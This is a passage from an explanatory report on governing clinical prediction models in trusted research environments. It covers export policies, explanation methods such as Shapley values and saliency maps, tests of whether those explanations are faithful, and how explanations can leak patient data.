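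Limiting the number of queries offers limited protection, because LiRA can work with a single answer about each patient if the attacker has suitable data for training comparison models. A limit of 100 queries a day would restrict how many patients an attacker could test but would not protect any one of them. The service could reveal less by returning only "alert" or "no alert" instead of an exact probability, but ward staff would then be unable to tell a risk of 31% from one of 90%.

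Hotchkiss and colleagues recommend exporting as few models as possible without hindering research. They propose an alternative for each of three reasons to export a model. A team that wants others to reproduce its work can publish the model inside the environment, where researchers apply for access as they would for a dataset. A team that needs outside data can use federation, which connects environments so that a model can learn from several datasets without moving the records. For use in clinical practice, the environment can host the model and return predictions.

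Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025) report in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* that the Dementias Platform UK data portal now has a risk assessment framework, secure model hosting and tools for federation. Hosting would be better suited to a memory clinic that needs a few predictions a week than to a ward that needs constant scores.

Data owners in the workshops felt simulated attacks gave them enough assurance to approve a release. They may be trusting the tests too much, because a failed attack, like a low audit result, may only mean the attack was weak. The operator should tell data owners which attacks it ran and how many records it used, so they can judge how thorough the testing was.

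### The argument over refusing every export

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) refuses all model exports. Its December 2025 policy let researchers ask to bring in a pre-trained model (UK LLC, 2025), but its May 2026 policy bans this. Researchers can still use AI methods inside the environment if they have approval.

The export ban is meant to prevent a model's parameters from accidentally disclosing participants' data, whatever the model's type or intended use. On imports, UK LLC noted in its December policy that generative models can predict a vast range of medical outcomes, many outside a project's approved purpose. In its May policy, it added that AI may raise participants' concerns about security, disclosure and unfair or biased results. UK LLC calls its position cautious, expects to review it, and says it will probably let researchers bring in more.

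Caution has some public support. In Hotchkiss and colleagues' workshop, 82% of participants were happy for researchers to use their data for AI inside a health data environment, compared with 12% outside one. The group was small, and the question was about where the data would be used, so the result doesn't show what people would think of a tested model leaving. Another advantage of a total ban is that staff can apply it without knowing how to attack neural networks.

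The main objection to banning the export of trained models is that a ban harms science and patients. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers who can't export trained models can't make their results reproducible. UK LLC encourages teams to share code through its internal repository, and others in the environment can use that code to repeat the training. But a hospital in another region needs to know whether the original model works on its own patients. Retraining with the same code on local data would produce a different model, so it wouldn't test the original.

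The harm to patients from banning model exports is harder to see than a privacy breach. If an exported model exposes 60 people, the operator may have to investigate and explain what happened. But nobody can identify or count the patients who get help later than they could have because a ban kept a good deterioration predictor off the wards. This is a reason to estimate both harms for each model, although the expected benefit is also uncertain until someone has tested the model in practice.

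The type of model should affect the decision. A ban is easier to defend for a large generative model, which takes a lot of work to test and could reveal many kinds of information, than for the 21-parameter version of the predictor. Researchers routinely publish logistic regression weights in a results table, and anyone with that table can rebuild the model. UK LLC's policy does not define an AI model, so it is unclear whether an output checker should treat those 21 numbers as a forbidden export or as an ordinary statistical result.

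## Explaining a model to an oversight body

The exit check measures what a model reveals about its training patients. It leaves open how the model arrives at a score, which an oversight body may need to know before approving the model or when investigating a complaint. No single method explains everything about a model, so the body should first decide what it wants to know. For the deterioration predictor, most requests come down to one of four questions:

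| Question | Who is likely to ask | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model rely on? | Data access committee, medical device regulator | A model simple enough to read, Shapley values averaged over many patients, or concept analysis |
| Why did this patient get this score? | Data protection authority handling a complaint | Shapley values for that patient, or a saliency map for an image |
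| What would have changed the score? | Ethics committee, public panel | Counterfactuals |
| Where does the model fail? | Medical device regulator | Error rates by patient group, with explanations of the errors |

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its predictions, and a local explanation covers a single output. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants in a March 2025 workshop thought global explanations were useful for regulators and local ones more relevant to clinicians. A regulator investigating one patient's death would also need a local explanation.

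### Models that people can read

The 21-parameter version of the predictor needs no separate explanation method, because its own calculation is a completely faithful explanation. Suppose its weight for lactate, a blood chemical that rises when tissues lack oxygen, is 0.4 per unit. A patient whose estimated risk would be 10% at a typical lactate of 1.5 has a lactate of 6.0. The difference adds 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 to z, which raises the estimated risk to 40%.

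A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so the predicted risk can rise at both very low and very high heart rates. A reviewer can still inspect the curve for each input. A short decision tree is just as easy to follow.

Readable weights can still be misleading. If lactate and bicarbonate, another blood measurement, usually change together, training can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the scores. Weights also describe patterns among past patients, so they are not evidence that lowering a patient's lactate would make that patient safer.

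The MHRA workshop report says that simpler models may work just as well as complex ones, and it rejects as a myth developers' common claim that they would have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. The AI Airlock pilot suggests that how well simpler models work depends on the data. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes tests of OncoFlow, a tool that summarises cancer patients' records and suggests treatments for hospital teams to discuss. Fixed text-matching rules could extract dates and numbers from medical reports, but struggled to link findings across reports written in different styles. The best language model configuration reached up to 90% accuracy.

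The deterioration predictor's inputs are already numbers, so a simple model is more likely to perform well. The team can train the logistic regression and the neural network on the same admissions and show the committee how much accuracy they would lose by choosing the logistic regression, which is easier to read.

### Dividing a score with Shapley values

A neural network has too many weights for people to read, so teams often use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. SHAP is the best-known software for calculating them.

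Suppose the neural network version estimates a 10% risk for a typical patient. If the software changes only the lactate to match a particular patient, the estimate is 25%. If it changes only the age, the estimate is 15%, and if it changes both, 40%. Together the two inputs add 30 points, but separately they add only 15 and 5, so there are 10 extra points to share. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

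| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 15 points (10% to 25%) | 15 points (25% to 40%) |
| Age, then lactate | 25 points (15% to 40%) | 5 points (10% to 15%) |
| Average | 20 points | 10 points |

Lactate receives 20 points and age 10, which sum to the 30-point rise. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

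The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's estimate when the software uses the patient's real values only for the inputs in S. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually evaluates a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

The result depends on which patients the software uses for comparison. Suppose an investigator compares the same patient with others who have an equally high lactate. The starting risk is now 25%, so lactate contributes nothing and age contributes all 15 points of the rise to 40%. Both results are correct, but the first explains why the patient scored higher than a typical inpatient, and the second explains why the patient scored higher than patients with equally high lactate. Readers therefore cannot interpret Shapley values unless the report names the comparison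 group. A hospital that adopts the predictor and uses its own patients for comparison will get different values from the same model.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk for patients with high lactate and 10% for everyone else, and ignores bicarbonate. Bicarbonate is always low when lactate is high, and high lactate is rare enough for the average estimate to be close to 10%. The Shapley values for a patient with high lactate depend on how the software fills in the inputs it treats as unknown:

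| Value used for an unknown input | Lactate | Bicarbonate |
|---|---|---|
| A typical patient's value | 20 points | 0 points |
| The value in patients who match on the known inputs | 10 points | 10 points |

Using typical values gives a correct account of what the model computes, but the software has to run the model on impossible patients, with high lactate and normal bicarbonate. Using matched patients avoids this but gives half the credit to an input the model never uses.

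The choice matters when a committee asks whether scores depend on ethnicity. If ethnicity isn't an input, the typical-value method gives it zero points, even if the model's use of postcodes raises the scores of one ethnic group. A committee would learn more by comparing scores and error rates between ethnic groups.

### Finding what would change a score

A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. Suppose the ward's alert threshold is 30% and the logistic regression gives the patient with a lactate of 6.0 a risk of 40%. The patient would have scored below 30% with a lactate under about 4.9. A lay panel can easily understand this, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the new value.

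A patient usually has several counterfactuals, and some, such as being 20 years younger, are useless. The team should therefore decide in advance which inputs the software may change and by how much. Reports should also warn readers that a counterfactual is not treatment advice, because lowering the lactate would lower the score but might not treat the underlying infection.

### Images and whole health records

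For a model that reads chest X-rays, most explanations are saliency maps, which colour the parts of the image that seem to matter most. The simplest kind calculates the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from a late layer of the network, after earlier layers have combined pixels into larger patterns.

A model of whole health records, such as Foresight, has tens of thousands of possible input codes, so a list of the important ones may be too long to help. Concept analysis instead tests whether a prediction depends on a broader idea, such as chronic kidney disease. A team collects records with and without the disease and finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that best separates them. It then moves the model's internal numbers for a patient along that direction and measures how much the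 prediction changes.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that can find patterns nobody has chosen in advance. It learns to rebuild the model's internal numbers, h, from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned pattern, each f measures how strongly that pattern is present for one patient, and b is a constant. A team might find a feature that is active mainly in records that mention dialysis, and label it "kidney failure". The team should then switch the feature off and check whether predictions of related events change, because the label is only a guess without this test.

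The dictionary also depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point could share as few as 30% of their features. The result came from a general language model, not a health model, but it is a reason not to treat one dictionary as a complete list of what a model has learned. Staff also have to read patient records to label the features, so this work belongs inside the environment. Even finished explanations can reveal information about patients.

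### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests to detect this. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A faithful map should change a lot in both tests, because neither network uses the patterns that linked the images to their original labels.

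Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

With integrated gradients, another common method, the direction of each pixel's influence changed almost as soon as the researchers randomised the network's top layers, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. A reviewer judging by eye could have accepted a map from a network that had lost much of what it had learned.

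*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. The researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so they knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. A hospital team could do something similar by adding an artificial mark to every pneumonia X-ray, training a model that relies on the mark, and checking whether the map highlights it.

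Researchers still use the original tests on newer models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies parameter randomisation to an image model designed to show how much each patch contributes. The model's maps changed greatly, so they passed the test, but this is only a minimum requirement. A map can depend on the parameters and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than a human benchmark, especially for small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. A poor match may mean that the map misrepresents the model or that the model is using the wrong part of the image. An oversight body would want to know about either problem, but the remedies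 are different.

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. One of their measures is simple enough for a committee report:

feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists / k

Suppose SHAP ranks the predictor's top five inputs for one patient as lactate, age, heart rate, oxygen level and creatinine. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictor's outputs on altered copies of the patient's record, and it ranks the top five as lactate, heart rate, temperature, age and sodium. The lists share three inputs, so feature agreement is 60%. Only lactate has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 20%.

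Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets, none of them medical. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple people when applied to a network that classified defendants' risk of reoffending from seven inputs. Rank agreement was mostly below 10% for a model that sorted news articles by topic. However, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

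The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two explanation methods may disagree only because they use different comparison groups, and methods that agree may still be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree more about it. Reports would then look more consistent, but a committee would lose a useful warning if the training made the methods agree on a wrong answer.

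Dishonest developers can manipulate SHAP and LIME to make a biased model look fair, as Krishna and colleagues note from earlier research. For a high-risk product, a regulator should generate its own explanations or ask an independent body to do so. This takes planning if the model can only be queried through a controlled service, because SHAP and LIME may need thousands of queries to explain one score. A limit of 100 queries a day would rule them out unless the service's operator ran the explanation software itself.

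### Testing whether explanations help clinicians

A faithful explanation is useful on a ward only if it helps staff make better decisions. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with breathing problems and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were also shown AI predictions, some of which came from deliberately biased models, such as one skewed towards predicting pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

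| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians were answering a survey and couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague, so the effect in a hospital may differ. Still, this is a serious problem for any safety plan that depends on clinicians noticing a biased model from its heatmaps.

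Clinicians still want explanations. The MHRA reports that 75% of the 16 clinicians in OncoFlow's survey said it was extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and only one was comfortable accepting recommendations without any explanation. The pilot also tested SmartGuideline, a tool that answers questions from clinical guidelines, with 19 trainee GPs. 83% of them found its answers moderately or strongly explainable, but the test did not establish how much explanation is enough. These surveys measured what clinicians value, whereas Jabbour and colleagues measured whether clinicians' decisions improved. A hospital could run a test like theirs before adopting the predictor, by mixing some wrong scores into a training exercise and comparing how many of those scores staff reject with and without explanations.

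### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations can't justify trust in an individual decision. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing which feature there affected the model's output, and a doctor may assume it was what a doctor would look for. They point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation across different groups of patients, and they see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

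Many of their critics use explanations this way, to find errors. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the models relied partly on features such as text markers near the edge of the image. These features differed between the sources of the COVID-19 images and the sources of the other images, so the models could use them to predict the label without detecting any sign of disease. The models scored well on held-out images from the same sources, which contained the same shortcuts, but their performance fell sharply on images from other hospitals. Validation at new hospitals could therefore have detected the failure without any explanation, but it would not have identified the cause.

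*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a problem that validation could have missed. A model that predicted pneumonia deaths had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. Data from another hospital with the same practice would have shown the same pattern, so the model could have passed external validation too. The model would have been dangerous only if doctors had used its score to decide who could safely go home. The researchers could see the problem because the model was readable, so the case supports simple models much more than it supports heatmaps.

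An oversight body should base approval on validation and use explanations to decide what to validate. Suppose average Shapley values show that a model relies heavily on whether a blood test took place at night. Staff tend to order tests at night when they are already worried, so the model may be detecting their concern instead of the patient's condition. The oversight body could ask for results from a hospital that takes routine blood samples overnight. If the model performs just as well there, it probably doesn't depend on staff concern.

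### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock has so far produced more evidence about what people want from explanations than about whether explanations are correct. The MHRA notes in its pilot report that the relevant standards don't define explainability requirements for AI medical devices, and that many devices in use, including some high-risk ones, are not fully explainable.

OncoFlow's developers used SHAP, LIME and a related method on reports about breast cancer. SHAP indicated that the cancer's spread to distant organs and the status of a protein called HER2 most influenced the system that extracted information. Both matter in choosing treatment, so the result is plausible. Clinicians then reviewed whether the outputs were meaningful and trustworthy. Their approval is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because an explanation can match medical knowledge and still misdescribe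 the model.

OncoFlow also retrieved sections of clinical guidelines and based its treatment suggestions on them. This kind of explanation is narrower than SHAP's but much easier to check, because a doctor can read the guideline and judge whether it supports the suggestion without knowing the model's parameters. The best version found the relevant European and English guidelines with 92% accuracy. Sections could still be wrong or missing, particularly for rare tumours, where the model could produce confident suggestions without support.

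The MHRA records that workshop participants were also concerned that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining. They thought too much detail could lower clinicians' confidence and too little could lead to blind trust, so they favoured a short summary that users can expand for more detail.

The second phase tested an alternative to heatmaps. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company Panakeia describes its work on PANProfiler Colorectal, which predicts from a routine microscope slide whether a bowel tumour has a particular fault in DNA repair. A separate AI classifier divided each of 545 slides into nine types of tissue and background. Panakeia then calculated the share of relevant tissue that was tumour:

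Tumour% = tumour / (tumour + lymphocytes + mucus + smooth muscle + normal cells + stroma)

Panakeia objects to heatmaps because two clinicians can read the same one differently, and because a laboratory can't easily set a numerical threshold for them. It can set one for tumour%, for example by sending a slide for conventional testing if less than 10% of the tissue is tumour.

Tumour% describes the slide, so it can show that there may be too little tumour for a reliable result, but not why the model called one tumour faulty and another normal. Panakeia says that differences in tumour content explain differences in reliability, but it doesn't report error rates at different tumour percentages. All the slides came from Leeds, and the tissue classifier can also make mistakes. Workshop participants preferred to combine measurements like this with other kinds of explanation.

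The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends explanations that support safe use, audits and scientific validity, and says developers should design and test them with clinicians and patients from the start. It also warns that users may check a device less carefully as they get used to it being right. Staff may also read its explanations less closely over time.

### A reporting package

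An oversight body could combine these methods in a four-part package. The predictor's team would prepare the first version inside the environment, and the hospital would update it after release.

**A standing model summary** covers one version of the model. It should state the intended use, the training population, the inputs, which inputs the model relies on most, and the known failures. It should also list what the model leaves out, such as a patient's wishes about intensive care. Participants in the MHRA workshop suggested a standard template for such statements, which would help a committee compare products.

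**Explanations by subgroup** show whether the model works differently for different patients. To measure reliance on an input, the team averages the size of its Shapley values, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divides by the total for all inputs. Some invented results for the predictor might be:

| Patients | Deteriorating patients missed | Reliance on lactate | Reliance on age | Reliance on night-time testing |
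|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Under 40 | 31% | 22% | 6% | 25% |
| 80 and over | 15% | 31% | 24% | 6% |

The predictor misses more of the younger patients and relies much more on night-time testing for them. The table does not prove that one causes the other, but it gives the team a specific fault to investigate. Without the error rates, a committee might dismiss the difference in reliance as harmless.

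**A faithfulness score** tests the explanations themselves. For 1,000 held-out patients, the team replaces the three inputs that the explanation ranks highest with typical values, and records how far the predictor's score moves. It then does the same with three random inputs:

faithfulness score = average change for top-ranked inputs / average change for random inputs

If the averages are 14 and 4 points, the score is 3.5. A score near 1 would mean the explanation was no better than picking inputs at random. Replacing inputs can create unrealistic patients, as in the lactate example, so the team should also report a parameter randomisation test and the feature agreement between two methods. None of these measures has a recognised pass mark, so they are mainly useful for comparing methods and noticing when a new version of the model is harder to explain.

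**A reliance alert** compares the model's use of its inputs now with its use during a reference period. If rⱼ is the reliance on input j, one simple measure is

shift = ½ × Σ |rⱼ(now) − rⱼ(reference)|

If reliance on lactate falls from 30% to 18%, reliance on oxygen level rises from 20% to 32%, and nothing else changes, the shift is 12%. The hospital could set the alert threshold just above normal week-to-week variation. The calculation doesn't need patient outcomes, so an alert can arrive before the label delay has passed.

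If nobody has retrained the model, its parameters are the same, so a shift means the patients or the recorded data have changed. For example, the laboratory may have started testing lactate only in the sickest patients. The alert can't show whether the predictor has become less accurate, so staff need to read it alongside other measures of drift. After retraining, the team should run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of patients, so that any shift comes from the model.

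Only some of this can accompany each score:

| Part of the package | Available for each prediction? |
|---|---|
| Standing model summary | No, the team writes one for each version |
| Shapley values for the patient | Yes, exactly for the logistic regression and usually as an estimate for the neural network |
| Counterfactual | Yes, preferably on request |
| Warning about poor or missing inputs | Yes |
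| Explanations and error rates by subgroup | No, they need many patients, and error rates also need outcomes |
| Faithfulness score | No, although software can repeat the replacement test for one patient as a rough check |
| Reliance alert | No, it needs a batch of recent predictions |

Ward staff may need only the score, the two or three inputs that contributed most to it, and any warning about the inputs. The hospital should store every input's contribution, along with the model version, the comparison group and the explanation method. If a patient complains six months later, an investigator can then see the explanation that staff saw, rather than one recalculated with different software and a different comparison group.

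## What explanations can reveal about patients

Most of the predictor's reporting package comes from patient records or from a model trained on them, so explanations can themselves reveal patient information. An oversight body usually asks for more detail to protect patients, but that detail can also expose them. For example, a committee that asks why the predictor misses patients with a rare disease may be asking about a dozen identifiable people. An explanation therefore has to pass the exit check before it leaves the environment, like any other file.

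Explanations can reveal patients in several ways:

- Some tools justify a score by showing real training cases, such as the five past patients who most influenced it.
- SHAP's usual summary plot has one dot per patient for each input. The dot's position gives the patient's Shapley value, and its colour shows whether the input was high or low.
- A team may explain a neural network by training a small decision tree to imitate it. As with any decision tree, one of its rules may describe a single patient.
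- Attribution scores, which say how much each input mattered, can differ systematically between training records and other records. This can reveal membership even if no record appears in the explanation.

### Three experiments on the same hospital records

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested explanations based on training cases and gradients. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tried to recover patients' inputs from Shapley values. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested counterfactual explanations. All three teams used versions of the same dataset about diabetic patients at 130 US hospitals, with models that predicted readmission. Their models and sample sizes differed, so their results are only roughly comparable.

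| Explanation | Result on the diabetes records |
|---|---|
| Five most influential training cases | The patient's own record appeared for 63% of training patients |
| Gradients | Membership guesses were no better than chance |
| Counterfactuals | True positive rate of 0.8% to 1.6% at a false positive rate of 1% |
| Shapley values | The attacker could estimate 39% of a patient's inputs after 100 queries, and 83% after 1,600 |

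Explanations that show real patient records revealed by far the most about training patients. Shokri and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 2,000 records. They measured a record's influence on a prediction as the change in the model's error after retraining without that record. For 63% of training patients, the five most influential records included their own. The same was true for every child under ten, a group that made up 0.2% of the data. An attacker who enters a neighbour's details and gets the same record back can be certain that the neighbour was in the training data. The team also recovered about 81 of the 2,000 records without knowing any patient's details, by choosing each query to avoid records they had already found.

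Gradients and counterfactuals reveal membership less directly. Training tends to push the decision boundary, which separates "alert" from "no alert", away from the training records. Small changes to a training patient's inputs therefore have less effect on the score, and the nearest counterfactual is further away. Shokri and colleagues measured how unevenly the gradient was spread across the inputs:

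spread = Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)²

Here φᵢ is the attribution score for input i, and φ̄ is the average score over all inputs. Their attacker calls a patient a member if the spread of the scores is below a threshold. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the distance from each patient to the counterfactual and usually treated a long distance as a sign of membership.

The gradient attack probably failed on the diabetes records because the network had hardly overfitted. The network was right about 64% of training patients and 61% of others. The same attack did better than guessing on records of Texas hospital stays, where a network choosing among 100 procedures was right about 98% of training patients but only 52% of others.

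The Texas records also had 6,170 inputs, compared with 127 for the diabetes records. In tests on artificial data, the gradient signal was almost absent below about 100 inputs and appeared between 1,000 and 10,000. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that more inputs made their attack stronger on artificial data. But their best result on real data came from home-equity credit records with only 23 inputs, where the true positive rate reached 5.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. The 20-input predictor is probably safer in this respect than a model of whole health records, but the number of inputs alone doesn't determine the risk.

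### Working backwards from Shapley values

Shapley values can reveal the inputs of the patient whose score they explain, even if that patient was never in the training data. For the logistic regression this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose an explanation lists each input's contribution to z. In the earlier example, lactate contributed 1.8, with a weight of 0.4 and a typical value of 1.5, so

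lactate = 1.5 + 1.8 / 0.4 = 6.0

Anyone who has the weights and the typical values can turn the whole list of contributions back into the patient's results.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar attack on models whose parameters they couldn't see. Their attacker sends about 100 records to the model, collects the Shapley values, and trains a small neural network to infer the inputs from those values. The attacker then uses this network to estimate someone else's inputs from their explanation. On average the estimates were off by 10% of an input's range, which for ages from 18 to 98 would be eight years. On census data the error was about 8%, compared with 19% for guesses based on how common each value was.

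A second version of the attack needs only random queries, not realistic records. It estimates only some inputs, and it does best on the inputs that most influence the model's output.

The hospital's archive of explanations therefore needs the same protection as the medical records, even if the archive contains no names or input values. Leaving a sensitive input out of the explanation may not keep it private either. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies, describes an experiment in which explanations still revealed a sensitive attribute after researchers had removed it, because other inputs were correlated with it.

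### Evidence from 2026

In the review by Oksuz and colleagues, the closest thing to a recent replication on health data is a test on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a membership attack from 58% to 77%, a much larger effect than Pawelczyk and colleagues found on the diabetes records. Oksuz and colleagues treat this result cautiously because it comes from a preprint with a different test design.

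Shokri and colleagues found that LIME explanations gave an attacker no advantage, but they tested only small models trained on 1,000 records. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that finding in *XposedMIA*. They used LIME's simple linear model to estimate a record's distance from the decision boundary, and report success rates of up to 0.95 with a single query per person. The attacker first needs about 30 records and must know whether each was in the training data. Since 0.95 is the best result, an operator should not expect the same rate for its own model.

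Some attacks would succeed without any explanation, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring the difference for the same attacker:

added leakage = attack success with the explanation − attack success without it

Whether explanations help an attacker work out whose records were used to train a model depends on what else the attacker can see. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the model's loss on each record. An operator could run its usual membership tests with and without explanations before deciding which ones a service may return.

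### Who could carry out these attacks

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading displayed training cases | A copy of the explanation | Anyone who receives it |
| Membership from gradients or counterfactuals | The person's record, an explanation for it, and similar data for setting the threshold | Staff at another hospital that uses the model |
| Membership from LIME | The person's record, an explanation for it, and about 30 records of known membership | A former member of the research team |
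| Inputs from Shapley values | Another patient's explanation, and about 100 queries to the same model | A hospital employee who obtains a complaint file |

An inspector inside the environment may already have the model, the records and the list of training patients, in which case explanations reveal nothing more about who was in the training data. The main risk is that the inspector looks at more patients' records than the task requires. A committee outside the environment normally receives a report and can't see patient records or query the model. It could read any training cases included in the report, but it couldn't carry out the other attacks.

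Later readers of an explanation are harder to predict. A committee may publish its papers, and a patient's relative or employer may already know most of the record needed for an attack. Oksuz and colleagues point out that limits on queries do little to protect an explanation that someone has shared or stolen.

Explanations can also make it easier to copy a model that is kept behind a controlled service. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which researchers built a 95% accurate copy of a model from 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 queries when they used ordinary answers. The operator would not see the queries an attacker sent to such a copy.

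### What each protection costs

| Protection | Cost in faithfulness | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | None for the groups in the report, but rare groups disappear | A reader can subtract one group from another |
| Averages | Differences between patients disappear, and opposite effects can cancel out | One unusual patient can dominate |
| Synthetic examples | The invented patient may be unlike any real one | The generator may copy a real patient |
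| Differentially private explanations | Random error, which is largest for small groups | The guarantee covers only some of the people involved |
| Full explanations only inside the environment | None | People outside have to trust the inspector |

Synthetic examples pair the model's genuine scores with invented patients, but they may still reveal information about real ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues got their strongest result on the credit records from counterfactuals produced by a generative model. They suggest that such models tend to produce examples closer to their training records than to other records. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) applies attacks on synthetic data to this problem. An operator should at least check how closely each synthetic patient matches a real one.

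Differential privacy can protect the training patients, the patient whose score the explanation describes, or both, but protecting each is a very different task. If a team trains the predictor with differential privacy, an explanation that uses only the finished model and one patient's inputs doesn't weaken the guarantee for the training patients. The guarantee no longer holds if the software retrieves similar cases or a comparison group from the training records.

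Protecting the patient whose score is being explained is much harder. Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy is unsuitable for this because it would require two very different patients to receive nearly the same explanation.

Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training could move the decision boundary, so that counterfactuals require larger and less practical changes. *Explanations Leak* (2026) also warns that differential privacy may make explanations less useful.

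Simpler measures have mixed results. Luo and colleagues rounded each input's Shapley values to as few as five levels, which hardly affected the attack that trains a network to work backwards. Releasing only the most important inputs reduced the number an attacker could recover, but not the accuracy of the estimates. The protections in *DeepLeak* (2026) did better, reducing membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%, according to Oksuz and colleagues. Those tests used images, so a hospital team would have to repeat them on its own records.

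### An importance plot for 12 patients

Suppose 12 of the predictor's training patients have the same rare disease, and a committee asks which inputs drive their scores. The software draws a summary plot with a row of 12 dots for each input, one per patient. Lactate adds 4 points to the scores of 11 patients, all over 50, and 28 points to the score of the other, who is 19. Anyone who knows a 19-year-old with the disease could find that person's dot in the age row. If the plot also lets readers follow one patient from row to row, they could see that the person's lactate was unusually high.

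An inspector inside the environment can see the full plot beside the 12 records and check whether the high lactate was a laboratory error, whether the predictor missed the patient's deterioration, and whether retraining the model without that patient changes it much. The operator should log which records the inspector opens and block copying. The inspector's written findings should go through the exit check, because a sentence about "one teenager with a very high lactate" reveals as much as the dot on the plot.

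For the committee outside, the obvious alternative is an average:

(11 × 4 + 28) / 12 = 6 points

An average of 6 points across 12 patients meets a minimum group size of ten, but it can still reveal one patient's value. If the team later removes the 19-year-old and reports an average of 4 points for the other 11, a reader can calculate that patient's value as 12 × 6 − 11 × 4 = 28 points. That patient also accounts for 39% of the group's total, so the average of 6 describes the other 11 poorly.

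Adding noise would make the average nearly useless. If the software caps each contribution at 20 points, the cap alone lowers the average to 5.3, and one patient in the group of 12 can change it by up to 20 / 12, or about 1.7 points. With an epsilon of 1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If five inputs share that epsilon, the standard deviation rises to about 12 points for each input, twice the original average. With 1,200 patients, it would be only 0.12 points.

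The committee should therefore receive averages for a larger group, such as 140 patients with related metabolic diseases, together with the inspector's findings on the 12 patients with this disease. Even if it saw every dot, the committee couldn't tell from so few patients whether the predictor works for them. If 5 of the 12 deteriorated and the predictor missed 3, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Members who doubt the inspector's account can ask to send their own specialist into the environment.

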